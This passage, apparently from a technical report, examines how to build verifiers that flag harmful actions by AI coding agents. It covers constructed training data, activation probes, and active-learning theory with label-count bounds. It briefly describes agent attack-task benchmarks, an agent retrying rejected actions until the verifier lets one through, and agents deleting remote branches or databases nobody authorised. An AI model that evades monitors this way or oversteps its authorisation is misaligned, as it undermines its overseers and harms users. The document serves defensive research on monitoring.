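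Another option is to give a live agent tasks likely to lead it to act harmfully. For *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) distilled 110 papers on threats to agents into 32 attack methods and 28 risk categories. From these they generated 7,308 tasks, each with two to five steps that look harmless on their own. They ran such tasks with the agent OpenClaw and kept both the runs that ended in harm and those in which the agent refused or stopped. Saunders and colleagues had suggested a similar approach in 2017, using an agent that explores aggressively and so encounters many catastrophes early.

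The easiest method is to have a language model write the whole run, including the user's request, the agent's commands and the computer's replies. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a pipeline that first picks a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail and a resulting harm, and can then write the same scenario in a safe or an unsafe version. It also adjusts the mix so that common risks don't crowd out rare ones. *StepGuard* (2026) describes safe and unsafe continuations of the same opening steps. In the old-branches example, one continuation might delete a local branch and the other a remote one. Such pairs supply harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones, which random sampling rarely does.

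### How well constructed examples stand in for real ones

A verifier may learn to detect how constructed examples differ from real ones instead of learning to detect harm. *DRAFT* (2026) lists several causes of these differences: generated runs reflect patterns specific to the model that wrote them, invented tools are simpler than real ones, and quality filters tend to remove borderline cases. *Fence* (2026) proposes having a second model try to tell generated examples from real ones, to help make the generated ones more realistic. This still requires some real examples of harmful actions, which the builder lacks.

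In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested a probe trained entirely on constructed examples, all written by GPT-4o. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state, and theirs flagged conversations in which a lot was at stake. The first examples relied too heavily on telltale words, so they added steps to vary the text and filtered out examples that such words gave away. The probe still relied on such words to some extent. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped doing so when they removed the word "emergency".

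On test sets drawn mostly from real conversations, the probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. If 100 of 100,000 actions were harmful, a verifier with these rates would catch 43 of them and block about 1,000 harmless ones. GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, and the researchers discarded cases it found ambiguous, so results on unfiltered traffic could be worse.

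Adding just 32 real examples from the setting where the probe would be used, half of them high-stakes, improved it considerably, and the constructed examples remained useful even alongside 256 real ones. For the coding agent, however, finding 16 real harmful actions by judging actions at random would take about 130 hours. Finding them in incident reports would be much faster.

Adding more constructed examples of the same kind may not make up for the missing real ones. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations. Probes for harmful replies were close to their best after about 80 conversations, while probes that judged whether a reply followed the user's instructions needed several times as many. The difference came mainly from how well probes trained on one kind of example worked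 on other kinds. Within a single kind, all the probes learned about equally fast, reaching half of their eventual improvement after about 7 to 17 examples.

Probes trained on real examples of the right kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 or higher, while those trained on generated examples reached between 0.84 and 0.96. For instruction-following, adding more generated examples of the same kind didn't close the gap, but rewriting the generator's prompts based on real examples raised the AUROC by up to 0.23. A builder with a handful of real incidents can therefore use them as patterns for the generator, but can't then use the same incidents as test cases.

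Checkervarty also offers a rule for estimating how many examples a varied concept needs. The number for a single kind is multiplied by

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T),

where K is the number of kinds and T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. Suppose a coding agent can do harm in 20 ways and each takes 12 examples. If T is 0.98, as it was for high-stakes conversations, about 20 examples in total should bring half of the improvement. If T is 0.80, as for instruction-following, it takes about 100. The rule is good only to within a factor of two or three, and Checkervarty tested it on at most six kinds. Judging whether a user authorised an action is probably closer to instruction-following than to spotting danger, so the higher number is the safer guess.

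For verifiers that read an agent's whole run, the evidence is more mixed. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes guard models (a term for verifiers and similar safety classifiers) trained on generated runs. Feng, Du and colleagues tested two of these models on a benchmark in the same format as their training data, and the models missed 2% and 4% of unsafe runs. On new runs by the agent OpenClaw, the models missed between 18% and 45% of unsafe runs, depending on which language model the agent used.

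Unfamiliar data explains only part of this increase. BraveGuard's own guards had trained on OpenClaw runs, yet one of them missed 5% on the first benchmark and 8% to 20% on the new runs, so the new runs are probably harder for any guard. The BraveGuard models did much better on them than AgentDoG's, which suggests that examples from a working agent are better training data than fully written ones. The variety of threats also seems to matter. In one test, a guard trained on a fixed, hand-written list of threats had a miss rate of 39%. Drawing the threats from recent research lowered it to 20%, and adding tasks aimed at the guard's mistakes lowered it to 9%.

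These guards also raise many false alarms. The accuracy and recall reported by Feng, Du and colleagues imply that their three guards flagged between 24% and 31% of safe runs, compared with about 20% for AgentDoG's. Overall accuracy was still high because at least 70% of the test runs were unsafe. In ordinary coding, where nearly every action is harmless, such a guard would often interrupt harmless work.

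Omitted safety steps are even harder to detect. Feng, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 generated runs and tested it on the 240 real ones that the engineers had checked. It found 58% of the omissions, up from 15% before training and more than any of the 14 existing models they tested. With 5,000 examples it found 32%, so each doubling added an average of about nine percentage points. With the same number of examples, the trained model found 58% of omissions when the generator planned the task and the omission before writing the run, compared with 45% when the generator wrote everything at once.

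Quality filters remove borderline cases, which are likely to be the greatest loss for a coding agent, since most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined depended on whether the user had agreed. A generator can easily write a run in which an agent wipes a database that nobody mentioned, and every filter will accept it as harmful. If the user asks the agent to clean up old branches and it deletes the remote ones, the run is more likely to look ambiguous and be discarded, although the verifier most needs to learn from such cases.

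## What selective questioning saves when every judgment is right

A builder who has examples of harmful actions and a large log of unlabelled ones has to decide which logged actions people should judge. Learning theorists can work out how many judgments a good choice saves in an ideal case, where people never make mistakes and at least one classifier available to the learner gets every action right. Real verifiers rarely meet either condition, but the ideal case shows where the savings come from and that they can disappear even when both conditions hold.

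The error ε is the share of all actions that a classifier gets wrong. At the assumed base rate, a verifier that allows every action has an error of only 0.001. Guaranteeing a miss rate below 5% therefore requires an error below 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

### What random labels cost

A passive learner gets labels for random actions and picks any classifier that fits them all. The number of labels it needs follows from the same reasoning as the zero-miss rule for testing. A classifier with an error of at least ε fits n random labels with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n. A test has to catch only one bad verifier, but a learner choosing among N classifiers has to rule out every bad one. The chance that at least one of them survives is at most N(1 − ε)^n, and to keep this below δ it is enough to have

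(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

labels. For a million classifiers, a 5% chance of failure and an error of 0.00005, this comes to about 336,000 labels, or 2,800 hours at 30 seconds each.

Most sets of classifiers are infinite, and for those the VC dimension d takes the place of ln N. It is the largest number of actions that the classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. Classifiers that block every action with a risk score above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single action either way but can't block the lower-scoring of two actions and allow the higher-scoring one. Classifiers that block one unbroken stretch of scores have a VC dimension of 2, because they can't block the outer two of three actions and allow the middle one. Linear classifiers, which block an action if a weighted sum of its features is high enough, have a VC dimension one more than the number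 of features.

The passive baseline is then about d/ε labels, times a logarithmic factor. A verifier that checks whole runs needs somewhat more. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) prove that for verifiers that look for the first faulty step in a chain of up to T reasoning steps, d is multiplied by only log T. If the same holds for agents, learning from runs of 100 actions doesn't take 100 times as many labelled runs, though each run takes a person longer to read.

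### A cut-off on a risk score

Selective questioning saves the most judgments when harm depends only on whether an action's risk score passes an unknown cut-off. Suppose the scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the learner has to find the cut-off to within 0.001. Few randomly chosen actions score that close to it, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 random labels, or about 1,500 for a 95% chance of success.

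An active learner can find the cut-off by binary search, the method that located the ends of a harmful stretch in the earlier example. It asks about the action in the middle of the range. If that action is harmless, so is every action with a lower score, and if it is harmful, so is every action with a higher score. Each answer therefore halves the remaining range, and ten answers narrow the cut-off to 1/1,024 of the original range.

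As Hsu points out in *Algorithms for Active Learning* (2010), a learner can label a whole pool of n actions this way with about log₂ n questions. For 100,000 actions that is 17 questions, which take less than nine minutes, compared with 833 hours for judging every action. Only 100 of the actions are harmful, but that hardly changes the number of questions. The first nine or so answers are all "harmless", and each one rules out the less risky half of the remaining actions, so by about the tenth question the search has reached the riskiest 0.1%. If harm were ten times rarer and the pool ten times larger, the search would need only three or four more questions.

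All this depends on a score that ranks every harmful action above every harmless one, which means an AUROC of 1. The probes McKenzie and colleagues trained averaged a little over 0.91.

### Asking only where classifiers disagree

Binary search needs a single score, but an algorithm that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994 works for any set of classifiers. It is known as CAL, after their initials, and has the following steps:

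1. Start with every classifier in the set.
2. Take the next unlabelled action from the log.
3. If all the remaining classifiers give the same verdict on it, record that verdict without asking anyone.
4. If any two of them disagree, ask a person, and discard every classifier that got the action wrong.
5. Go back to step 2. When the log runs out, return any remaining classifier.

The remaining classifiers are called the version space, and the actions on which at least two of them disagree form the region of disagreement. If people have judged an action scoring 0.4 harmless and one scoring 0.9 harmful, the version space contains all cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.9. An action scoring 0.3 needs no judgment, because all of these cut-offs allow it. An action scoring 0.7 does need one, and that judgment will move one end of the range to 0.7.

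When the verdicts recorded in step 3 are always right, the perfect classifier fits every label, so CAL never discards it. Whenever all the remaining classifiers agree on an action, their answer is therefore correct. CAL ends up with as many correct labels as a passive learner that had people judge the whole log, and it never needs more judgments. With a cut-off in the middle of the range, CAL asks people to judge about 14 of the first 1,000 actions on average. Binary search needs only ten judgments because it picks the most useful action each time, while CAL takes actions in the order they arrive.

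The builder can find out whether an action is in dispute without listing every classifier in the version space, which no computer can do when the space is large. One way is to train one classifier with the action labelled harmful and another with it labelled harmless. If both can also fit all the earlier labels, the version space contains classifiers that disagree about the action, and a person has to judge it.

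### The disagreement coefficient

How much CAL saves depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as bad classifiers drop out. The disagreement coefficient θ measures this. For any r, take all the classifiers that differ from the perfect one on at most a share r of actions, and find the share of actions on which any of them disagree. Then

θ = the largest value, over all r > 0, of (share of actions in dispute) / r.

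When scores are spread evenly and each classifier is a cut-off on the score, the classifiers within r of the perfect one have cut-offs at most r above or below its cut-off. They disagree only on scores in that band of width 2r, and dividing the width by r gives a θ of 2.

The number of labels CAL needs is roughly θ · d · log(1/ε), and Hsu's proof of a similar bound shows why. Suppose the region of disagreement covers a share D of all actions. To halve it, CAL only has to discard every classifier with an error rate above D/(2θ), because by the definition of θ the rest can disagree on at most θ · D/(2θ) = D/2 of the actions. Every classifier in the version space agrees with the perfect one outside the region of disagreement, so all its errors fall inside. A classifier with an error rate above D/(2θ) therefore gets more than 1/(2θ) of the actions in that region wrong.

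So the learner has to solve a passive learning problem inside the region with a target error of 1/(2θ), which takes about θ · d labels, again leaving out smaller factors. Each halving of the region takes the same number of labels, however small the region has become, and log₂(1/ε) halvings bring both the region and the error below ε. A passive learner needs more labels for each further halving of the error, because fewer and fewer random actions fall where the remaining classifiers differ.

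The table applies the proof to the earlier example, with a million classifiers, a target error of 0.00005 and a 5% chance of failure. Reaching that error takes 15 halvings.

| Disagreement coefficient | Labels per halving | Labels in total | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79 | 1,200 | 10 |
| 10 | 391 | 5,900 | 49 |
| 100 | 3,900 | 59,000 | 490 |
| 1,000 | 39,000 | 586,000 | 4,900 |
| Passive learning | – | 336,000 | 2,800 |

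With a coefficient of 1,000, the bound exceeds the number of labels passive learning needs, so it guarantees no saving.

*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) cites a lower bound showing that no algorithm can improve on the factor θ · d for every problem. But some algorithms do better than CAL on particular problems, because CAL asks about any disputed action, even one whose label would rule out very few classifiers. Hsu's example is linear classifiers that split evenly spread data exactly in half. Their coefficient is between about 0.8√d and 3.1√d, or between 8 and 31 for 100 features. On this problem, CAL needs about √d times as many labels as algorithms that look for the most informative actions.

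### When harm could be anywhere

The saving is much smaller if the harmful actions fill a narrow stretch somewhere in the middle of the range instead of everything above a cut-off. Hsu calculates that θ is then 1 divided by the share of harmful actions, or 4 if that is larger. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, θ is 1,000.

The coefficient is so large because a classifier can block a tiny stretch in the wrong place and still have an error barely above 0.001. It misses the 0.1% of actions that are harmful and wrongly blocks hardly any others. The wrong place can be anywhere, so for every action, at least two classifiers this close to the perfect one disagree about whether to block it.

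*Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) describes what CAL does in this situation, using rectangles in a plane instead of stretches on a line. Each "harmless" answer settles only the action it is about, as long as no answer has been "harmful". After 500 such answers, CAL still needs a label for the next action, just as a passive learner would. Finding the first harmful action takes about 1,000 labels, as in the earlier example of a stretch this narrow. The disputed region shrinks to the two ends of the stretch only after that action is found.

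Locating the same 100 harmful actions among 100,000 can therefore take either 17 questions or more than 1,000. Rarity makes selective questioning useless only if the learner also has no idea where the harm is.

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, found that a single number, the star number, separates the easy sets of classifiers from the hard ones. Suppose a set contains a classifier that labels s actions in some way, for instance by allowing them all, and, for each of those actions, another classifier that gives the opposite verdict on that action and the same verdict on the others. If the first classifier is the right one, the learner has to ask about all s actions to be sure, because each answer rules out only one alternative. The star number is the largest s for which the set contains such a group of classifiers.

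For cut-offs, the star number is 2, because only the actions immediately below and above the cut-off can change verdict without any other action changing too. For single stretches, it is infinite, because a stretch can contain any one action and no other. If every stretch must be at least w wide, the star number is about 2/w.

When every label is right and the star number is finite, the number of labels needed grows only with log(1/ε), whatever the data. If the star number is infinite, some data require on the order of 1/ε labels even with the best algorithm, about as many as passive learning. Hanneke and Yang prove that the star number is also the largest value the disagreement coefficient can take on any data. But even a finite star number may be too large for selective questioning to help much. For stretches at least 0.001 wide, it is about 2,000.

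A coding agent's verifier can easily face this kind of problem. Suppose a company has 5,000 old branches on its server, and a colleague still depends on one of them. A verifier that can learn an exception for any single branch has a star number of at least 5,000. If nothing distinguishes that branch from the others, people may have to judge nearly 5,000 deletions to find it, which takes about 42 hours. Asking colleagues which branches they use would be much faster.

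### Trees and linear classifiers

A builder usually has several features or risk scores and doesn't know which matter. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, consider a learner with D different rankings of n actions, one of which, unknown to the learner, puts all the harmful actions at the top. A separate binary search on each ranking takes about D · log₂ n questions, or 340 for 20 rankings of 100,000 actions. Their algorithm needs only on the order of D + log₂ n, which is 37 here before a constant factor. It uses each answer for all the rankings at once, and every few questions it either discards a ranking or removes a fixed share of the actions still in doubt.

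This saving applies to decision trees with a single test, such as "block if more than 50 files change". With two tests, it can disappear in the worst case. If a tree blocks only actions that satisfy both tests, then on some datasets the tests can be chosen to block any one action and allow the rest, so the learner may have to ask about all n actions.

Real data may be easier than that. In *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026) calculated the first explicit bound on the disagreement coefficient for deeper trees. The bound grows with (ln n)^h, where h is the height of the tree, if the data form a regular grid and no path through the tree tests the same feature twice. They showed that both conditions are necessary. A path that tests a feature twice can isolate a narrow stretch of its values, which brings back the problem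 with stretches on a line.

Even under these conditions, the bound is of little use to a builder with 100,000 logged actions. Leaving out constants, it is about 1,500 for trees of height three and 200,000 for height five, about twice the number of logged actions. The true coefficient may be much lower, since Soltani Moakhar and colleagues prove a far smaller lower bound.

For linear classifiers, the number of labels needed depends directly on how rare harm is. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) gives a lower bound of about d/(p · log m) labels, where d is the number of features, p is the share of the rarer class and m is the number of unlabelled actions to choose from. With 100 features, a base rate of 0.001 and 100,000 logged actions, this is about 8,700 labels, or 72 hours, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Logging more actions helps very little, because halving the bound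 would take 10 billion of them.

### Questions about made-up actions

So far the learner could ask only about actions in the log. On some problems, it needs far fewer labels if it can also make up actions to ask about. Wang and Dughmi (2026) compare the two settings in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*. When actions have two features, they can lie along a curve so that a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others. A learner that can ask only about those actions has to go through them one by one. If it can also ask about points off the curve, it can find the line by repeated halving, which reduces the number of labels from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε). Made-up actions don't help find a single harmful stretch on a line, because they offer no clue about where the stretch is.

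A language model could write such questions for a coding agent by changing one detail of a case at a time. In the old-branches example, the cases could differ only in whether the branch last changed yesterday, a month ago or two years ago. Wang and Dughmi warn that made-up inputs can be unnatural or hard to interpret. For example, a person can't judge a point halfway between a force push and a file search, even though it may make sense as a list of numbers.

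A large enough log can sometimes replace made-up actions. In *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, Sharma (2026) treats each action as a direction in feature space and studies linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. The log is as good as made-up actions, apart from smaller factors, if no flat slice through the origin contains a positive share of the actions and every range of directions, or its mirror image, contains some. If either condition fails, the learner may need about 1/ε labels again, even with an unlimited log.

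Data about a coding agent's actions would probably fail the first condition. Many features of these actions are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a command touches a remote server, and all the actions for which the answer is "no" lie in one flat slice of the feature space. The log might also have to be enormous, because in Sharma's method the size it needs grows exponentially with the number of features, even for evenly spread data.

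### What changes with a real verifier

Most current verifiers are neural networks, for which these bounds are almost useless. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Active Learning with Neural Networks*, cite a result that a network's VC dimension grows roughly with the number of adjustable weights times the number of layers. For a network with a million weights in ten layers, the dimension is on the order of 100 million. Dividing that by an error of 0.00005 gives two trillion labels. Yet Checkervarty's probes for harmful replies, which read an already trained network, were close to their best after about 80 examples. The bound is so much higher because it has to hold for the worst possible data and doesn't account for what a network has already learned.

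Much less is known about the disagreement coefficient of neural networks. It is at most 1/ε when the learner ignores differences smaller than ε, but at that value CAL saves nothing. Zhu and Nowak identify some special conditions under which it is smaller, and leave a full analysis for future work. The coefficient is likely to be high because a large network can usually fit either label for a new action along with all the earlier labels. Nearly every action is then in dispute, so CAL would ask about nearly all of them.

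Zhu and Nowak also prove that a network that can abstain can learn from a number of labels that grows only as a power of log(1/ε), even without a perfect classifier. But another factor in their bound can grow exponentially with the number of features, and they show that no algorithm can avoid this in general.

If no classifier in the set is perfect, CAL can fail without any sign of trouble. Suppose that 80 of the 100 harmful actions have very high risk scores, while the other 20 are branch deletions that score around 0.3. Once a person has judged an action with a score of 0.5 harmless, CAL infers that every action with a lower score is harmless too, so nobody judges the deletions. The resulting cut-off fits every label collected, but the verifier misses at least 20% of harmful actions. If people labeled the whole log, as in passive learning, the labels would show that no cut-off fits them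 all.

Hsu calls the assumption of a perfect classifier a potential "self-fulfilling delusion" for this reason, and warns that many other active learning methods have similar problems. This may partly explain why, as Hanneke reports, some of them have done worse than passive learning in practice. A builder who also judges a few random actions from the part of the log that CAL treats as settled would have some chance of noticing that the assumption is false.

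The theory also assumes that the actions a verifier checks in use are drawn independently from the same source as the actions it was trained on. Balcan, Blum and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when a system responds to a rejection by trying something else until the verifier accepts. If a verifier misses one in 20 variants of a harmful action, and the misses are independent, an agent that tries 14 variants has a 51% chance of getting at least one through.

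Balcan, Blum and colleagues therefore propose a stricter goal: a verifier that accepts no faulty solutions on most problems. If people can supply every acceptable solution to each training problem, the number of problems needed still grows only with the logarithm of the number of classifiers. If they supply just one random acceptable solution per problem, it can grow in proportion to the number of classifiers. For a million classifiers, that means a factor of a million instead of 14. A coding task usually has far more acceptable solutions than anyone could list. They leave open whether active learning could reduce these numbers.

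Finally, people make mistakes. If each of the 17 answers in the binary search had a 12% chance of being wrong, which is how often a person disagreed with the labels in Ji and colleagues' test, at least one would be wrong 89% of the time. A mistake on the first question would do the most damage. If a person calls the middle action harmful, the learner never asks about anything above it, and the finished verifier blocks half of all actions. People are unlikely to make that mistake about such a clearly harmless action, but if they did, no later answer would contradict it.

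## What selective questioning saves when some errors are unavoidable

Correcting human mistakes takes relatively few judgments if the mistakes are random. In the 17-question binary search, a builder can ask nine people each question and take the majority answer. If each person errs 12% of the time, independently of the others, the majority gets about one question in 500 wrong. The search then fails only about 3% of the time and takes 153 judgments, or 76 minutes.

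Extra votes don't help if people share a misunderstanding, or if they split about equally because the action is ambiguous. They also don't help if every classifier available to the learner gets some actions wrong, and finding the best one then takes many more labels.

### Best-in-class error and excess error

The best-in-class error, ν, is the lowest error of any classifier in the set the learner may choose from. The excess error is how much worse the learned classifier is:

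excess error = error of the learned classifier − ν.

From here on, ε is the target for the excess error. If the best classifier differs from people's labels on 5% of actions, a target of ε = 0.01 allows the learned classifier to differ on up to 6%. Theorists call this setting agnostic because the learner assumes nothing about how the labels were produced. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes the objective as a classifier not much worse than the best of its type.

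Labelling mistakes can raise ν, because the learner compares classifiers with the labels people give. Missing information can raise it too. For example, a verifier that sees the command to delete branches but not the conversation can't tell an authorised deletion from an unauthorised one. ν can also rise because the set of classifiers is too simple. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where every example has one fixed right label, but the rule behind the labels may lie outside the set.

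A verifier can have a low excess error and still have a high miss rate. In the earlier example with cut-offs, 20 of the 100 harmful actions were branch deletions with low risk scores. If blocking them would also block thousands of harmless actions, the best cut-off misses them, and so does any learner that comes close to it. No number of judgments will bring the miss rate below 20%. To lower it further, the builder has to give the verifier more information or a richer set of classifiers.

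CAL discards a classifier after a single contrary label, so it fails when even the best classifier makes some errors. If the best classifier has an error of 5%, it is more likely than not to contradict at least one of 14 random labels, and almost certain to contradict at least one of 100. CAL would then discard it and continue with worse classifiers, or have none left once every classifier has contradicted a label.

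### Discarding only what is provably worse

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, solved this problem with an algorithm called A², short for "agnostic active". It treats each label as evidence instead of proof:

1. Start with every classifier in the set.
2. Find the region where the remaining classifiers disagree, and ask people about random actions from it.
3. For each remaining classifier, use the labels to calculate a range that very probably contains its true error.
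4. Discard every classifier whose lowest plausible error is above the highest plausible error of some other classifier.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the remaining classifiers can differ in error by at most ε.

Suppose people judge 400 disputed actions. A cut-off of 0.6 gets 20% of them wrong, 0.7 gets 22% wrong and 0.8 gets 30% wrong. The 95% intervals are about 16–24%, 18–26% and 26–34%. A² can discard 0.8 but must keep the other two until it has more labels. The real algorithm needs wider intervals because they must hold for all the classifiers at once.

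*Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (2021) credits A² as the first general algorithm for this setting. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues use A²'s elimination rule in their 2026 algorithm for decision trees.

### When people are almost evenly split

Close calls limit how many judgments any choice of questions can save. Suppose a tenth of the actions in a collection are vague clean-up requests, on which people's verdicts split 55 to 45, and the builder doesn't know which verdict is more common. One classifier blocks all these actions and another allows them. Both are right about everything else, so one has an error rate of 4.5% and the other 5.5%.

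To find the better one, the learner has to discover which way the majority leans. This is like telling a coin that lands heads 55% of the time from one that lands heads 45% of the time, and it takes about 270 judgments to be right 95% of the time. An active learner can take all 270 from the disputed clean-up requests, but it can't make any one judgment more informative. A passive learner needs about 2,700 judgments because only one random action in ten is a clean-up request.

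The same reasoning gives the general rates. If the disputed group makes up a share 2ν of all actions, both classifiers have an error of about ν. When their errors differ by ε, the split is ε/(4ν) away from even. The number of coin tosses needed to detect this imbalance is proportional to its inverse square, and so to ν²/ε². Passive learning needs 1/(2ν) times as many labels, a number proportional to ν/ε². If there are d such groups to settle separately, both numbers are d times as large.

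In 2006, Kääriäinen used this comparison with a coin to prove that active learning can need on the order of 1/ε² labels. When the best classifier in the class is known to have an error of at most ν, the lower bound is on the order of ν²/ε². Halving ε therefore quadruples the bound, whereas learning a cut-off from perfect labels takes only one more question.

If each action has a fixed right verdict and actions recur, the learner can sometimes get by with fewer labels by memorising answers. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when two classifiers differ on at most K distinct examples, an active learner needs no more than K labels to choose between them. A passive learner needs about K^(1/3)/ε, or 464 for K = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. But a coding agent rarely repeats exactly the same action in the same context. When two classifiers can differ on an unlimited number of examples,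 passive learning can again need about 1/ε² labels, even though every example has a right answer.

The number of labels needed also depends on how common nearly even splits are. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, study a condition under which such splits can occur but are rare, with a parameter α between 0 and 1 measuring how rare. For passive learning, they prove that the best possible number of labels is proportional to d/ε^(2−α), which closes a twenty-year-old gap. With d = 50 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 5,000 labels when α is close to 1, 50,000 when it is one half and 500,000 when it is close to 0. Their result requires the best possible classifier to be in the set.

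The verifier can also abstain on close calls, and *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* shows that this can restore an exponential saving in labels. But people then have to judge those cases later, while the agent waits. If clean-up requests make up a tenth of 100,000 actions and the verifier refers all of them to a person, that adds up to 10,000 judgments.

### How Hanneke removed the disagreement coefficient

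Passive learning needs about dν/ε² labels in general. In *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, the error after m random labels includes the terms √(νd/m) and d/m. Setting the first term equal to ε and solving for m gives dν/ε², and doing the same with the second adds d/ε.

A learner can do better by narrowing down where the classifiers differ. Suppose that all the remaining disputes fall in a region that contains a share D of all actions. Inside it, the best classifier's error can be as high as ν/D, and an excess error of ε overall allows ε/D. Passive learning inside the region then takes about

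d · (ν/D) / (ε/D)² = d · ν · D / ε²

labels, so the number shrinks in proportion to the region.

For A² and most of its successors, D is the share of actions on which at least two of the remaining classifiers disagree. Once all the remaining classifiers have error rates close to ν, that share is at most about θν, where θ is the disagreement coefficient. The bound is therefore about θ · d · ν²/ε². When θ is greater than 1/ν, this is larger than the passive bound, so it guarantees no saving. For linear classifiers that split evenly spread data in half, θ is between about 6 and 22 with 50 features. At ν = 0.05, 1/ν is 20, so the upper end of that range is too high for a guaranteed saving.

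Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that θ isn't needed in the leading term, the part of the bound that dominates when ε is small enough relative to ν. For every set of classifiers, the best possible leading term is the passive one multiplied by a factor proportional to ν. That makes it about d · ν²/ε², the same form as the lower bound, and he gave an algorithm that achieves it. Theorists had tried for two decades to determine whether such a general saving was possible.

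θ can be dropped because any two good classifiers disagree on few actions, even when the whole set disagrees on many. Two classifiers with errors of about ν can disagree on at most about 2ν of all actions, because one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. But different pairs disagree in different places, so the region where at least one pair disagrees can be much larger. In the example of a narrow harmful stretch that could be anywhere, this region covered every action, although any two good classifiers gave the same verdict on nearly all of them. A² treats the whole region as disputed.

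According to Hanneke, Wang and Xu, the 2025 algorithm isolates regions where estimates of error vary a lot, and gradually prunes the set of classifiers. They use similar ideas in their own passive algorithm, MERIT, which works in rounds:

1. Discard the classifiers that do clearly worse than the best one in the current region.
2. Look for two remaining classifiers that have nearly the same error but differ on many actions.
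3. Move the actions on which they differ into a separate region, and repeat step 2 until no such pair is left.
4. Start the next round inside the separate region, with a stricter limit on the error and a looser one on the noise.

At the end, MERIT returns a classifier that does well in every region.

The separation helps because which of two classifiers is better depends only on the actions where they differ. Outside the separate region, the remaining classifiers differ on few actions, so random noise has little effect on the comparison. If they differ on about a share ε of actions, comparing them takes about d · ε/ε² = d/ε labels. Most of the uncertainty is inside the separate region. If an active learner can keep that region to about a share ν of all actions, the formula above gives d · ν²/ε², the leading term in Hanneke's theorem.

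| Method | Share of actions in dispute | Leading term | Labels for d = 50, ν = 0.05, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | 1 | d · ν/ε² | 25,000 |
| A² and its successors, if θ = 10 | θν | θ · d · ν²/ε² | 12,500 |
| Hanneke's algorithm | about ν | d · ν²/ε² | 1,250 |

### What the bounds come to in practice

With all constants set to 1, passive learning needs 208 hours of judging in the table's example and Hanneke's algorithm needs about ten, a reduction by a factor of 1/ν, or 20. If the best classifier were wrong on 20% of actions, the factor would be only 5. Experiments with uncertainty sampling similarly show smaller reductions when the best classifier makes more errors.

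Both methods also need an additional d/ε labels, which here is 5,000, four times active learning's leading term. Including them brings the totals to 30,000 labels for passive learning and 6,250 for active learning, so the saving falls from a factor of 20 to about 5. Active learning's leading term is larger than d/ε only if ν² is larger than ε, which at ν = 0.05 means a target ε below 0.0025.

The number of additional labels actually needed may be lower than d/ε for an easy set of classifiers, but it isn't always zero. When ν is zero, the leading term is also zero, but Hanneke and Yang showed that sets with an infinite star number, such as linear classifiers with two or more features, can still need about 1/ε labels.

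The same calculation requires many more labels when d is much larger. People often build a verifier by training one linear layer on a language model's internal representation of an action. If that representation has 4,096 numbers, d is about 4,096. The leading terms are then about 2 million labels for passive learning and 102,000 for active learning, and d/ε adds about 410,000 to each. One person would need more than two years of full-time work to provide the roughly 512,000 labels for active learning.

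These figures are for the worst possible data, in which each of the 4,096 directions might matter and has to be learned separately, so they are not a forecast of what a builder will need. In a trained language model's representation, a few directions already carry most of the relevant information. If 20 directions mattered and the builder knew which, the leading terms would be 10,000 and 500. A representation like that may be why Checkervarty's probes needed so few examples.

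Setting the constants to 1 can also make the figures too low. In the clean-up request example, ν²/ε² is about 20, but the learner needed 270 judgments. The formulas are more useful for comparing methods and seeing the effect of changing ν or ε than for estimating how many judgments to collect.

For the coding agent, ν can't be above 0.001 if the labels are correct, because a verifier that allows every action already achieves that error rate. The example with ν = 0.05 fits a collection in which harm is common, such as a balanced training set. The next table compares that example with two versions of the coding agent, all with d = 50. In both versions, the best verifier makes ten real errors in 100,000 actions and the target allows five more. In the last row, people also mislabel 1% of actions at random.

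| Setting | ν | ε | Passive leading term | Active leading term | Additional d/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection where harm is common | 0.05 | 0.01 | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Coding agent, labels right | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 2,000,000 | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| Coding agent, 1% of labels wrong | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 200,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

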